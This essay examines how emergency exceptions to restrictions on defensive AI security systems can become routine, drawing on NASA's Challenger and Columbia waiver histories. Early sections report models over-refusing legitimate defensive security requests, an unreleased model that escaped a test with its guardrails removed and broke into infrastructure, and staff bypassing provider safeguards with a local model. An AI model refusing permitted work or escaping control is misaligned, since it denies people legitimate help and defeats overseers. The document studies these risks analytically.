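# How emergency exceptions to AI safety restrictions become routine, and how to keep them rare

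## What an emergency exception is and why it might become routine

An emergency exception lets someone exceed a safety restriction for a limited time because of an urgent danger. An ambulance driver who runs a red light relies on one. In AI, the idea comes up mainly in cybersecurity, where companies use AI systems to detect, block or repair attacks, including attacks by other AI systems. Developers and operators restrict what this defensive AI may do, and some security professionals want those restrictions relaxed during an attack. Hazardous industries have long experience with approved departures from safety rules, and some of it is discouraging. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, after its staff had come to accept known faults.

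### What the restrictions are

A restriction is a rule or technical safeguard that limits what an AI system may do, or who may use it and for what purposes. Defensive AI usually works under several restrictions at once. These are applied in different places, which affects how each can be lifted.

Developers train language models to refuse requests that look harmful, such as requests for working malware. This tendency is part of the model, so a customer cannot simply switch it off. Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block whatever resembles misuse. A provider can loosen a classifier for one trusted customer without changing the model. Access limits determine which tools, accounts and networks the system can reach. For example, an AI system without credentials for a substation's control network cannot open a breaker there, whatever text it produces.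 Human approval requirements make the system wait for a person to confirm an action before taking it.

Operators can set the human approval requirement separately for different kinds of action. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for security managers, sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and suggests a level of autonomy for each. At the lowest level, a person does the work. At the middle level, the AI system acts after a person approves. At the top level, it acts on its own and a person audits the result. An emergency exception to human approval temporarily moves some actions from the middle level towards the top.

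### Why people want to free the defender

The argument for an emergency exception is that a restricted defender may lose to an unrestricted attacker. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced a version of this problem in July 2026, when an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of its production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. That meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code to commercial models, and the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. The staff then ran the analysis on the company's own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

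Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that defenders responding to an incident cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, and that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission". Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, uses the title term for the time a security team loses when safeguards built for the general public stop legitimate work. Attackers avoid this delay because they can pick a model that does not refuse. Bianco wants defenders either to keep a fallback model ready or to use one that never refuses. The second option goes well beyond an emergency exception because it also removes the restriction on ordinary days.

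The size of the penalty is unclear. Bianco writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but Hugging Face gives no figure for a delay and reports finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The company also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Both advocates have commercial interests, since Bianco writes for Cisco's threat-research arm and Delangue's company distributes open models. Bianco also recounts that the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test for which its guardrails had been deliberately removed. So this emergency was caused in part by lifting a restriction, which is also a proposed remedy for future emergencies.

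*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on how often models refuse to help with defensive security work. It uses 2,390 conversations from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three language models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses in a machine. All three models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models.

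In the study, models refused 21.8% of requests in which the students mentioned their authorization and 11.6% of those in which they did not. Campbell and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who also make them. A model cannot verify a typed claim that there is an emergency, and if it accepted such claims, anyone could get past the restriction by making one. For an exception to work, an accountable person therefore has to grant it outside the conversation by changing permissions.

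Human approval also causes delay. An AI system can isolate a laptop or block a malicious domain within seconds, but early detection achieves very little if the response then waits for approval, as Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel points out in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026). He would let the system take small, reversible steps alone and narrow its authority as actions become harder to undo or reach further. This would address much of the concern about delay without any emergency exception. If an action is safe enough for the system to take unsupervised whether or not there is an emergency, the ordinary rules should allow it. Exceptions are for actions that are risky enough to need approval normally, in situations where waiting may do more damage than a mistake.

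### Why write an exception down

A company could refuse to have an emergency exception and hold its AI system to the same restrictions in every circumstance. Machiavelli gave the classic reply five centuries ago in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*. He observed that republics act slowly because no council or magistrate can do much alone, which is dangerous when a problem will not wait. A republic that has no lawful way to act fast must then either keep its rules and be ruined or break them to survive. In the chapter's heading, Machiavelli added that the harm comes from authority that citizens take for themselves, not from authority that others freely give them.

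In the Hugging Face case, the providers' safeguards had no emergency exception that the company's staff could use in time, so the staff ran a model on Hugging Face's own machines instead. This broke no rule, because the providers' rules did not apply there. But the restriction protected nobody, and the providers could neither watch the work nor limit it. When a company's own rules have no emergency exception, an improvised workaround is likely to be worse. Someone might give the AI system an administrator's password, or turn off the approval prompt and forget to turn it back on. A written exception at least records who used it and when.

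However, making a departure from the rules legitimate also makes it easier. An engineer who would hesitate to break a rule has much less reason to hesitate over filling in a form that permits the same thing. How much easier it becomes depends on the details of the provision.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company runs a defensive AI for power utilities. Normally, the AI may read logs and cut a single office computer off the network without asking. It needs a duty engineer's approval before it disables a control-room operator's account, blocks traffic between a control room and its substations, or changes software on control equipment. The company's emergency exception lets the AI take all of these steps for 72 hours without a human approving each one. The exception is meant for emergencies such as an intrusion that continues over a weekend, when few engineers are available. The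 company expects two qualifying emergencies a year.

The exception carries risk even when the company uses it as planned. Slankamenac, in IT-Online, suggests that an organization that lets an AI agent act immediately should accept that perhaps one or two percent of its actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand, but he is discussing business processes that can tolerate such mistakes. If the utilities' AI system took 300 actions in 72 hours, the same rate would mean three to six mistakes, and on a control network one of them might interrupt the power supply. Two such emergencies a year would total 144 hours, or 1.6% of the year, and the company might sensibly accept that much exposure in return for a faster defence.

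### How the exception becomes the ordinary way of working

Suppose the first two uses go well. A utility then reports a suspicious login just before a storm, and a manager invokes the exception to be safe. The company invokes it again when two engineers fall ill during a busy week. Within a few years it is using the exception monthly. At 72 hours per use, that adds up to 864 hours, or about a tenth of the year. 122 consecutive uses would cover the whole year, and each could have a proper request, a signature and no incident.

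IRMI's *Normalization of performance deviations*, a piece for risk managers, describes the general pattern. People under pressure adopt a lower standard and intend to return to the higher one when things calm down. Nothing bad happens and the pressure continues, so they use the lower standard again. Each success makes the next use easier, until the lower standard becomes the norm and nobody sees it as a departure.

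The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the usual term, normalization of deviance, for the process by which an organization comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. The result is drift, a gradual change in accepted practice that nobody adopted as policy. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, on Schneier on Security, quotes a definition of hers in which the process also involves "some kind of organizational acceptance". The concept is relevant to emergency exceptions because they are a form of organizational acceptance prepared in advance.

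The acceptance often takes the form of a waiver, a written approval to depart, in a particular case, from a requirement that stays in force for everyone else. An emergency exception, by contrast, is a standing provision. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, found that NASA staff signed and recorded each waiver after an extra review, and that the document showed they had followed the rules, although "waiving" a safety rule can sound to outsiders like ignoring it.

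This also separates normalization of deviance from deliberate rule-breaking. An engineer who secretly disables the approval prompt to please an impatient customer has decided that the benefit outweighs the rule. Scholars call this the "amoral calculator" model of organizational failure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with cases in which competent people sincerely believe they are acting safely. Vaughan searched NASA's records for misconduct but gave up that hypothesis when she found that the apparent violations complied with NASA's procedures, which had permitted the departure from the original standard. At the utilities' company, an auditor who looks only for missing signatures may likewise find nothing wrong in a year with 40 emergencies. More paperwork may not help either. Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules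 and compliance requirements are enough on their own when the problem develops while people are following the rules.

An exception becomes routine through a series of decisions rather than a single bad one. A manager who invokes it for a false alarm has made a mistake that colleagues can identify and correct. Vaughan traced a change that took nearly a decade, in which each accepted risk served as a precedent for accepting the next, and no single approval seemed to abandon the standard.

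An open change of policy can lead a company to the same practice as drift. After a year of evidence, the company might conclude that human approval adds nothing when the AI system blocks traffic to a substation, rewrite the rule and tell the utilities. That could be wise or foolish, but someone has made the decision and given reasons, and the utilities can object. Organizations sometimes discover that a rule was too strict by departing from it without harm. If the exception is needed every month, the honest course may be to change the rule. But the company should not keep the strict rule on paper, for customers and regulators to read, while working under the loose one.

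Barkett and colleagues concede that AI companies' revisions of their own safety policies are equally consistent with normalization and with learning, so the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. They propose a partial test based on what came before each revision. New safety information suggests learning, while a competitor's move suggests normalization. A company can apply the same test to its exceptions if it has recorded why it used each one.

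### What the author of an exception has to settle

Whoever writes the 72-hour provision for the utilities' company must answer five questions, and a loose answer to any of them would let the provision go from being used twice a year to twelve times.

- What triggers it? "An intruder on a control network" and "a heightened threat" would produce very different numbers of emergencies.
- Who approves it? The manager who answers for keeping customers happy is usually the easiest person to reach, and has the most to gain from saying yes.
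- How do people review the requests? *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* warns that approvers come to trust an AI system's proposals too readily, and the same could happen with requests to invoke the exception.
- When does it end? Seventy-two hours is a clear limit until the attack is still going on in hour 71 and someone asks for a renewal, an extension past the original end date.
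- How does the company count its use? It expects two emergencies a year, so someone has to notice the third and have the authority to do something about it.

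## How approved waivers made known faults acceptable at NASA

More than eight years before the Challenger accident, engineers knew about the fault that destroyed the shuttle. Between 1977 and 1986, NASA staff tested the faulty seal, classified it, approved a waiver for it and repeatedly discussed it before launches. Most of these steps followed the agency's procedures, and together they kept the shuttle flying with a seal that some NASA engineers had called unacceptable. The main record is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually known as the Rogers Commission.

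### The joint and the first warnings

The contractor Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Workers joined the segments at the launch site, and two rubber O-rings sealed each of these "field joints". The secondary ring backed up the primary, and a layer of putty shielded both from the burning fuel. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. That expectation was the original baseline, the standard against which people compare the next departure.

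In 1977, a test crew filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The designers had calculated that pressure would squeeze the joint tighter. Instead, its metal parts bent apart, opening a gap of up to 0.052 inch (1.3 millimetres) at the primary ring. Thiokol's engineers did not think this proved that the joint would cause trouble, and scheduled no further tests of it.

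Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, took the result more seriously. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and recommended altering the joint. He then drafted two memos that John Miller, a branch chief, signed and sent to his superior. The 1978 memo said proper sealing was mandatory to prevent a catastrophic failure, and the 1979 memo called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either, and the joint stayed as it was.

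### How the joint came to need a waiver

NASA sorted the shuttle's components by what would happen if they failed. According to the Presidential Commission, failure of a Criticality 1 component would mean losing the vehicle or the lives of the crew, and failure of a Criticality 2 component would mean losing the mission. Everything else was Criticality 3. An added R meant that the component had a backup, so both would have to fail to cause the loss. In November 1980, NASA listed the field joint as 1R, while acknowledging in the same entry that nobody could verify that the backup ring would work once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager at the time of the accident, later said he would have called a joint with that description Criticality 1.

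After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a field joint's primary O-ring, the deepest erosion they ever found on such a ring in a recovered booster. Before every launch, NASA held a series of Flight Readiness Reviews, which started with the contractors (Level IV) and rose through the project managers at Marshall and other centres (Level III) and the program manager in Houston (Level II) to headquarters (Level I). Nobody reported the erosion at the headquarters review for the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

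New tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the backup ring, and in December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1. The shuttle's requirements called for "fail-safe" subsystems, which could suffer a failure and still allow the mission to end successfully. A Criticality 1 component did not meet that standard, so it could fly only with a waiver.

Glynn Lunney, then the program manager, approved the reclassification based on written agreement from some offices in Houston and a phone call with Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall. According to the Presidential Commission, he did so without convening the Program Requirements Control Board, although members of that board signed the paperwork. Michael Weeks signed the waiver at headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two officials told investigators that the waiver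 was meant to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied. He recalled that people in the program had considered the boosters one of the least worrisome parts of the shuttle.

Everyone should have understood from the new classification that the joint depended on one ring, but few people changed their minds. Lunney still assumed that the backup would work unless the parts fit together badly. Thiokol and Marshall kept writing 1R on their problem reports, and Marshall's tracking system still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident. So NASA had formally accepted a joint with a single dependable seal, while many of the people who approved later flights thought it had two.

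### Erosion gets a limit

On the tenth mission, in February 1984, hot gas damaged a field joint and a nozzle joint (where the booster's exhaust nozzle attaches). Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed. On that basis, headquarters approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The design allowed no erosion, but there was now an official limit for it, and the calculated maximum was about 5% below the amount missing in the test.

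After the accident, Mulloy described the margin as a factor of two and a half. He compared the worst previous damage to a field joint, 0.053 inch, with a later test in which a ring sealed despite losing 0.125 inch. His arithmetic was roughly right, but the comparison held only if the next flight would be no worse than the worst one before it. The margin was much smaller when measured against the damage that Thiokol's model allowed for.

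One safety check probably made the damage more common. Before launch, technicians pumped air into the space between the two rings to test whether they sealed. At low pressure, the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the pressure. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that could let hot gas reach the rubber. In the first nine flights, inspectors found one damaged field joint. Once the test pressure reached 200 pounds per square inch, they found damage on more than half of the missions. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA understood the connection but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure each joint passed the leak test.

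In January 1985, the shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Hot gas got past the primary ring of a field joint and, for the first time, heat affected a secondary ring. Thiokol reported that cold had made this more likely and that the next flight could show the same behaviour. It still concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to the managers above him at Marshall, but the presentation at headquarters was a single chart that did not mention temperature.

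### A launch constraint that Mulloy waived six times

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held, but it had lost 0.032 inch. In February, Thiokol had predicted that rings in that type of joint would lose at most 0.070 inch (primary) and 0.004 inch (secondary).

Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching until engineers have fixed it or shown that it will not recur on the next flight. He then waived the constraint for each flight that followed, issuing six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last mission.

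These waivers resemble a modern emergency exception more closely than the 1983 waiver does. The 1983 waiver covered the joint indefinitely, but each of Mulloy's covered only one flight, so he had to decide again every time. In principle, NASA had six chances to stop. But Mulloy described the decision as a check on whether the latest damage fell within previous experience and test results, and each safe landing added to that experience.

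The constraint also covered less than the evidence suggested it should. It applied to the nozzle joint but not to the field joint, which had a weaker backup ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for one joint, it should at least have been suspect for the other. He answered that the damage to a secondary ring had seemed new and more serious, whereas erosion of primary rings was already familiar.

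In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a solution. Closing it would have ended the flight-by-flight reviews. When Rogers asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why he had proposed this, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that an engineering director at Marshall wanted old items cleared. Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but that the staff who ran the system mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. They made that entry on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger launched. The constraint did not come up in the readiness review.

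### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, according to testimony recounted by the Presidential Commission. By then, even these engineers' standard for an acceptable launch had shifted. Their limit was the temperature of the January 1985 flight, on which hot gas had got past a primary ring. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest for a delay, explained that he had been comfortable with flying in normal circumstances, meaning within the data they already had.

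George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund dropped his objection, and Thiokol recommended launching. Lund later testified that he had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would not work, whereas Marshall had always required Thiokol to prove that it would.

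The data supported the engineers' case more strongly than they showed. The participants compared only the flights on which inspectors had found damage, and those were spread over a range of temperatures. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but only three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above.

### Vaughan's five steps

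In her 1996 book on the launch decision, Vaughan divided this history into a repeated five-step cycle: a signal of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle launches. In early 1984, for example, the signal was the eroded rings. Thiokol acknowledged it in a problem report, and engineers reviewed the evidence by calculating the maximum erosion. Headquarters then accepted the risk, and the next shuttle launched in April.

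If each cycle had started from the original design, the fourth or fifth would have looked as alarming as the first. But engineers compared new damage with what officials had accepted last time, so each step looked small:

| Date | What NASA was prepared to fly with | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flight | O-rings that hot gas never touches | The design |
| March 1983 | A joint with one dependable ring | Tests and the record of an earlier rocket |
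| March 1984 | Erosion of the primary ring | A more damaged ring had sealed in the laboratory |
| February 1985 | Hot gas passing the primary ring | Brief exposure, and a backup ring |
| July 1985 | A type of joint in which a primary ring had failed completely | A stronger leak check would prevent a repeat |
| January 1986 | A colder launch than any before | Nobody could prove that the joint would fail |

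NASA's grounds for accepting erosion in February 1985 included a backup ring that it had officially stopped relying on two years earlier. Anyone who compared that decision with the 1983 waiver could have spotted the contradiction. But the headquarters chart cited the spring 1984 review, which had already accepted erosion.

### Whether anyone broke the rules

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". It described Mulloy's six waivers as a "strange sequence" and treated them as a failure of the system for tracking problems. Vaughan, by contrast, saw such waivers as compliance with NASA's procedures.

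Much of the Commission's own evidence supports her. Every Criticality 1 component needed a waiver, so the procedure required the one issued in 1983. Mulloy testified that a constraint obliged him to address the problem at the next readiness review, which makes a waiver the expected result of a satisfactory review. He had the authority to waive the constraint and did so, but he had also imposed it and was responsible for having the boosters ready to launch.

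However, Marshall clearly broke at least one rule. NASA required project offices to tell the program manager in Houston about launch constraints, and the Commission found that Marshall did not. Aldrich, the program manager, and Jesse Moore, who chaired the headquarters review, approved Challenger's last flight without knowing that the constraint or the waivers existed.

Other problems went unreported without breaking any rules, because NASA had relaxed its reporting requirements. Until March 1983, Marshall had to report almost all problems and trends to the Johnson Space Center in Houston. A revision that month limited the duty to problems with shared hardware and with connections between the shuttle's main parts, which left out most flight-safety problems. Johnson's director of safety proposed the change, and later explained that the old requirements were unproductive now that the shuttle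 was operational.

Full compliance might not have saved Challenger. If Marshall had reported the constraint, Aldrich or Moore might have asked harder questions. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told investigators that he would have insisted on a design change had he known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup. But he said this after the accident. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion, and headquarters let the flights continue. Marshall and Thiokol had advised fixing the joint at an accelerated pace and said it was safe to keep flying meanwhile, but the Commission thought the history they presented was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

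Vaughan's account therefore seems right about the main danger, even if NASA's compliance was less complete than it suggests. An auditor who checked the paperwork in 1985 would have caught the missing notice to Houston but found the 1983 waiver and the successive decisions to accept erosion in order. To notice the drift, someone had to compare the latest acceptance with the original requirement and ask whether NASA would have approved the whole change at once. An auditor at the utilities' company in the earlier example would likewise have to compare the latest request with what the company originally counted as an emergency.

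### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle to a fault it had known about for decades. Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and pieces ranging from the size of popcorn to the size of a briefcase came off in flight. *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on the accident, reports that engineers at first thought this was dangerous. Even a light press of a thumbnail could mark parts of the shuttle's heat shield. The original specification therefore ruled out foam shedding, so foam loss violated a requirement from the start.

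Foam may have come off on every mission, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003). Foam from the left bipod ramp, near where the tank joined the shuttle, came off on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. NASA repaired the damage between flights and increasingly treated it as a maintenance matter. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) notes that foam loss was so frequent that NASA downgraded it from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item" months before the Columbia disaster. In January 2003, a piece from the left bipod ramp struck Columbia's wing soon after launch. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

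The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification, and it criticized how the agency handled waivers in general. By then, more than 3,000 waivers covered components whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. A waiver that old may rest on tests that later flights have contradicted, as the prediction of O-ring erosion did, and nobody will find out unless someone reviews the waiver.

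After electrical and engine faults on a launch in July 1999, NASA commissioned an independent review of the shuttle program, whose members warned the agency to guard against accepting risk solely because of prior success. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* reproduces the board's account of the same habit in the years before Challenger, when managers under schedule pressure increasingly accepted components that performed below specification because earlier flights had succeeded.

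Columbia strengthens the case for normalization of deviance, since the same agency repeated the pattern after a famous accident and a public inquiry. But it is not independent confirmation, because members of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had Vaughan's theory in mind as they interpreted the evidence. A hearing transcript shows that she was among the experts invited to address the board, and the board used her term in the heading of its comparison of the two accidents.

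### What the shuttle cases can prove

Sociologists and accident investigators studied these two faults because they destroyed shuttles. NASA accepted thousands of others that did not. If we look only at the disasters, we learn that accepted faults preceded them, but not how often an accepted fault leads to disaster. Some of NASA's waivers were surely sensible, because no rocket meets every requirement and an agency that insisted on it would never launch. Even someone who knew in 2002 that one accepted fault would soon destroy a shuttle would have had more than 3,000 waivers to search, and might not have started with the foam.

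Hindsight can make these faults look more obvious than they were at the time. The Commission remarked that the rise in O-ring damage was easy to recognize "in retrospect". Marshall's director of quality assurance agreed that the data "just jumps off the page", but only once somebody had assembled it properly. Some observations at the time were also reassuring. On one flight in October 1985, gas leaked past the O-rings at 75°F, and participants in the final teleconference cited this as evidence that cold was not to blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process* reported that even after Columbia's loss, NASA officials doubted that foam had caused it, so they were probably sincere in thinking the foam harmless before the flight.

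One reply, which I find only partly convincing, is that people gave clear warnings before the accident. Ray and Miller did so in the 1970s. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a failure in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". That October, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report with the word "HELP!" But a program with thousands of critical components presumably produces many worried memos, and we remember the ones that came true. Boisjoly admitted in the teleconference that he could not put numbers on his concern.

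The predictions that Thiokol wrote down in advance are better evidence. In February 1985, its engineers predicted that a nozzle joint's primary ring would erode by at most 0.070 inch. A flight in April produced 0.171 inch of erosion, nearly two and a half times as much. No hindsight was needed to see that the erosion had exceeded the written limit and that the analysis behind the limit must be wrong. Yet nobody at the headquarters review in July mentioned that the erosion had exceeded the prediction. Comparing cold and warm flights did not require hindsight either, because NASA already had the data and the engineers had raised the subject of temperature themselves. In a passage quoted by *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the accident board said that both disasters lacked signals that might have changed managers' minds, including trend analysis.

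Sedlar and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside NASA. They searched four databases in February 2021, excluded papers that discussed only the shuttle, and kept 33 works on high-risk industries, including healthcare, oil and gas, rail and firefighting. They found seven recurring components: people getting used to a risk, production pressure, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, and the quality of the response to early warnings. Production pressure featured in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers.

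This shows that specialists in very different industries recognize the pattern in their own work. It does not show how common the pattern is, because Sedlar and colleagues found the papers by searching for "normalization of deviance" and similar terms. A study of a hospital where staff departed from a rule for years and then returned to it would probably not use those terms, so the search would miss it. Similarly, the number of papers that mention production pressure measures how often writers blame it, not how often it causes drift.

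The evidence is also thin. By the review's count, 21 of the works relied on secondary data and seven others were case studies. Many were conceptual articles, and several of the healthcare papers analyzed malpractice claims, so they also started from cases that ended badly. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and only one team member coded the texts. They describe their model as preliminary and untested, and say they cannot offer specific interventions.

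A few studies avoid choosing cases by their outcome. In one study of 28 interviews, experienced pilots described growing used to the risks of flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced pilots. In another, researchers observed and interviewed train drivers and found that the drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals in order to run faster. These studies support the claim that people grow used to departures, but they cannot show how often this leads to an accident.

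Another study covered in the review compared the anomalies NASA recorded on successive shuttle missions. Reports fell as successful flights accumulated before each of the two disasters. Repairs could explain some of the fall, but the researchers thought it more likely that staff had stopped reporting what they now considered normal. Sedlar and colleagues recommend experiments in which people judge invented scenarios that differ in one detail, to separate the effect of a harmless outcome from other changes in an organization over time.

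## Why uneventful use and competition make the next exception easier

NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. Anyone who approved that launch could point to the record as evidence of safety, and so could a manager at the utilities' company after 24 uses of its emergency exception without an accident. Such a record is evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence than people tend to feel it is. Costs and competition make the problem worse by rewarding whoever approves one more use.

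### What 24 successes prove

Suppose that every use of the exception carries the same unknown chance of a serious accident, p, and that no use affects any other. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that 24 in a row go well is (1 − p)²⁴. The larger p is, the more surprising such a run would be. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, which here means finding the value of p that would give a clean run only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117. So after 24 successes, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is still about 12%, or roughly one use in eight or nine. (For a quick estimate, divide 3 by the number of uses.)

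The true rate may be far lower than 12%, but the company cannot establish this from the record alone. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, it would need 299 uses without an accident, which would take about 150 years at two uses a year.

Even a small risk per use adds up. If each use has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 10% over ten uses (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% over a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A company would take 50 years to reach a hundred uses if it invoked its exception twice a year, but only a little over eight years if it invoked it monthly, even though no single use would be more dangerous.

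Both calculations assume that every use carries the same risk, independent of the others. That assumption fails if an attacker adapts. If intruders learn that the company's AI system acts without approval for 72 hours after an alarm, they can set off an alarm on purpose and then plant false signs that a healthy substation is under attack. They can also watch several uses before they attack. In that case, 24 quiet uses against ordinary criminals would be poor evidence about the twenty-fifth, which might be the riskiest so far.

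### Feynman on success as evidence

Richard Feynman's appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle, which ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A record of 24 flights could not support that figure. By the method above, supporting it would take about 300,000 flights without a loss. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought that special care might get the failure rate of such rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

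He also objected to what NASA counted as a success. The designers had not expected the O-rings to erode, so an eroded ring was a warning even when the shuttle landed safely. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Gas had eaten a third of a radius into one ring, and test rings failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. Even if the bridge stays up, there is "no safety factor at all", because the design did not allow for any crack. Like Mulloy's factor of two and a half, the figure was also valid only if the next flight was no worse than earlier ones, and nobody understood why erosion varied.

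A count of accidents therefore leaves out useful information. Feynman reasoned that if the true risk had been 1 in 100,000, NASA should have seen only perfect flights, but it kept seeing damage. The utilities' company could make the same mistake. Suppose its AI system blocks traffic to the wrong substation during an emergency, and an engineer happens to notice and reverses the block before anyone loses power. The company might file this as a use without an accident, but on Feynman's reasoning it is evidence against the exception.

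### How small steps add up

The calculations above treat every use as the same, but exceptions can also grow. Feynman found an example in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule seems to have been that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time being certified. It later applied the rule to individual parts, which it replaced often. Then some blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, dropping the factor of two even though blades had already cracked by that point. Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman allowed that this argument might be correct, since cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but the rule had become much looser than the original.

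Suppose the utilities' company lets each approved period be up to 5% longer than the last. The first approval could extend the 72 hours by 3.6 hours, which hardly seems worth arguing about. After n approvals, the limit could reach 72 × 1.05ⁿ hours, so fifteen approvals could slightly more than double it, to about 150 hours. The fifteenth would add about seven hours to a limit of nearly 143, so it would look as modest as the first. The limit could double in seven and a half years if the company invokes the exception twice a year, or in 15 months if it does so monthly.

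With a fixed baseline, the company would compare every request with the original 72 hours, so a 5% tolerance would never allow more than 75.6 hours, however many approvals came before. The limit has to apply to the total, because if the company added 5% of the original 72 hours with each approval, the period would still double after 20 approvals.

Duration is easy to measure, but the threshold for what counts as an emergency can also fall, and the number of systems the AI may change can grow. These changes make the safety record a less reliable guide to the next use. If the first ten uses lasted 72 hours and involved a confirmed intruder, they are weak evidence about a use that lasts six days and starts with a suspicious login.

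The model shows only how far the limit can move under the rule. If approvers shortened the period as often as they lengthened it, the limit would go up and down without changing much overall. For the limit to double, most of the changes have to lengthen it, so we also need to explain why approvers keep agreeing to extensions.

### Experiments on near misses

Part of the explanation is psychological. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. People often treat it as a success rather than a warning.

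Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, had already run experiments of the kind Sedlar and colleagues recommend. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. Managers who are judged this way have little reason to worry about a near miss.

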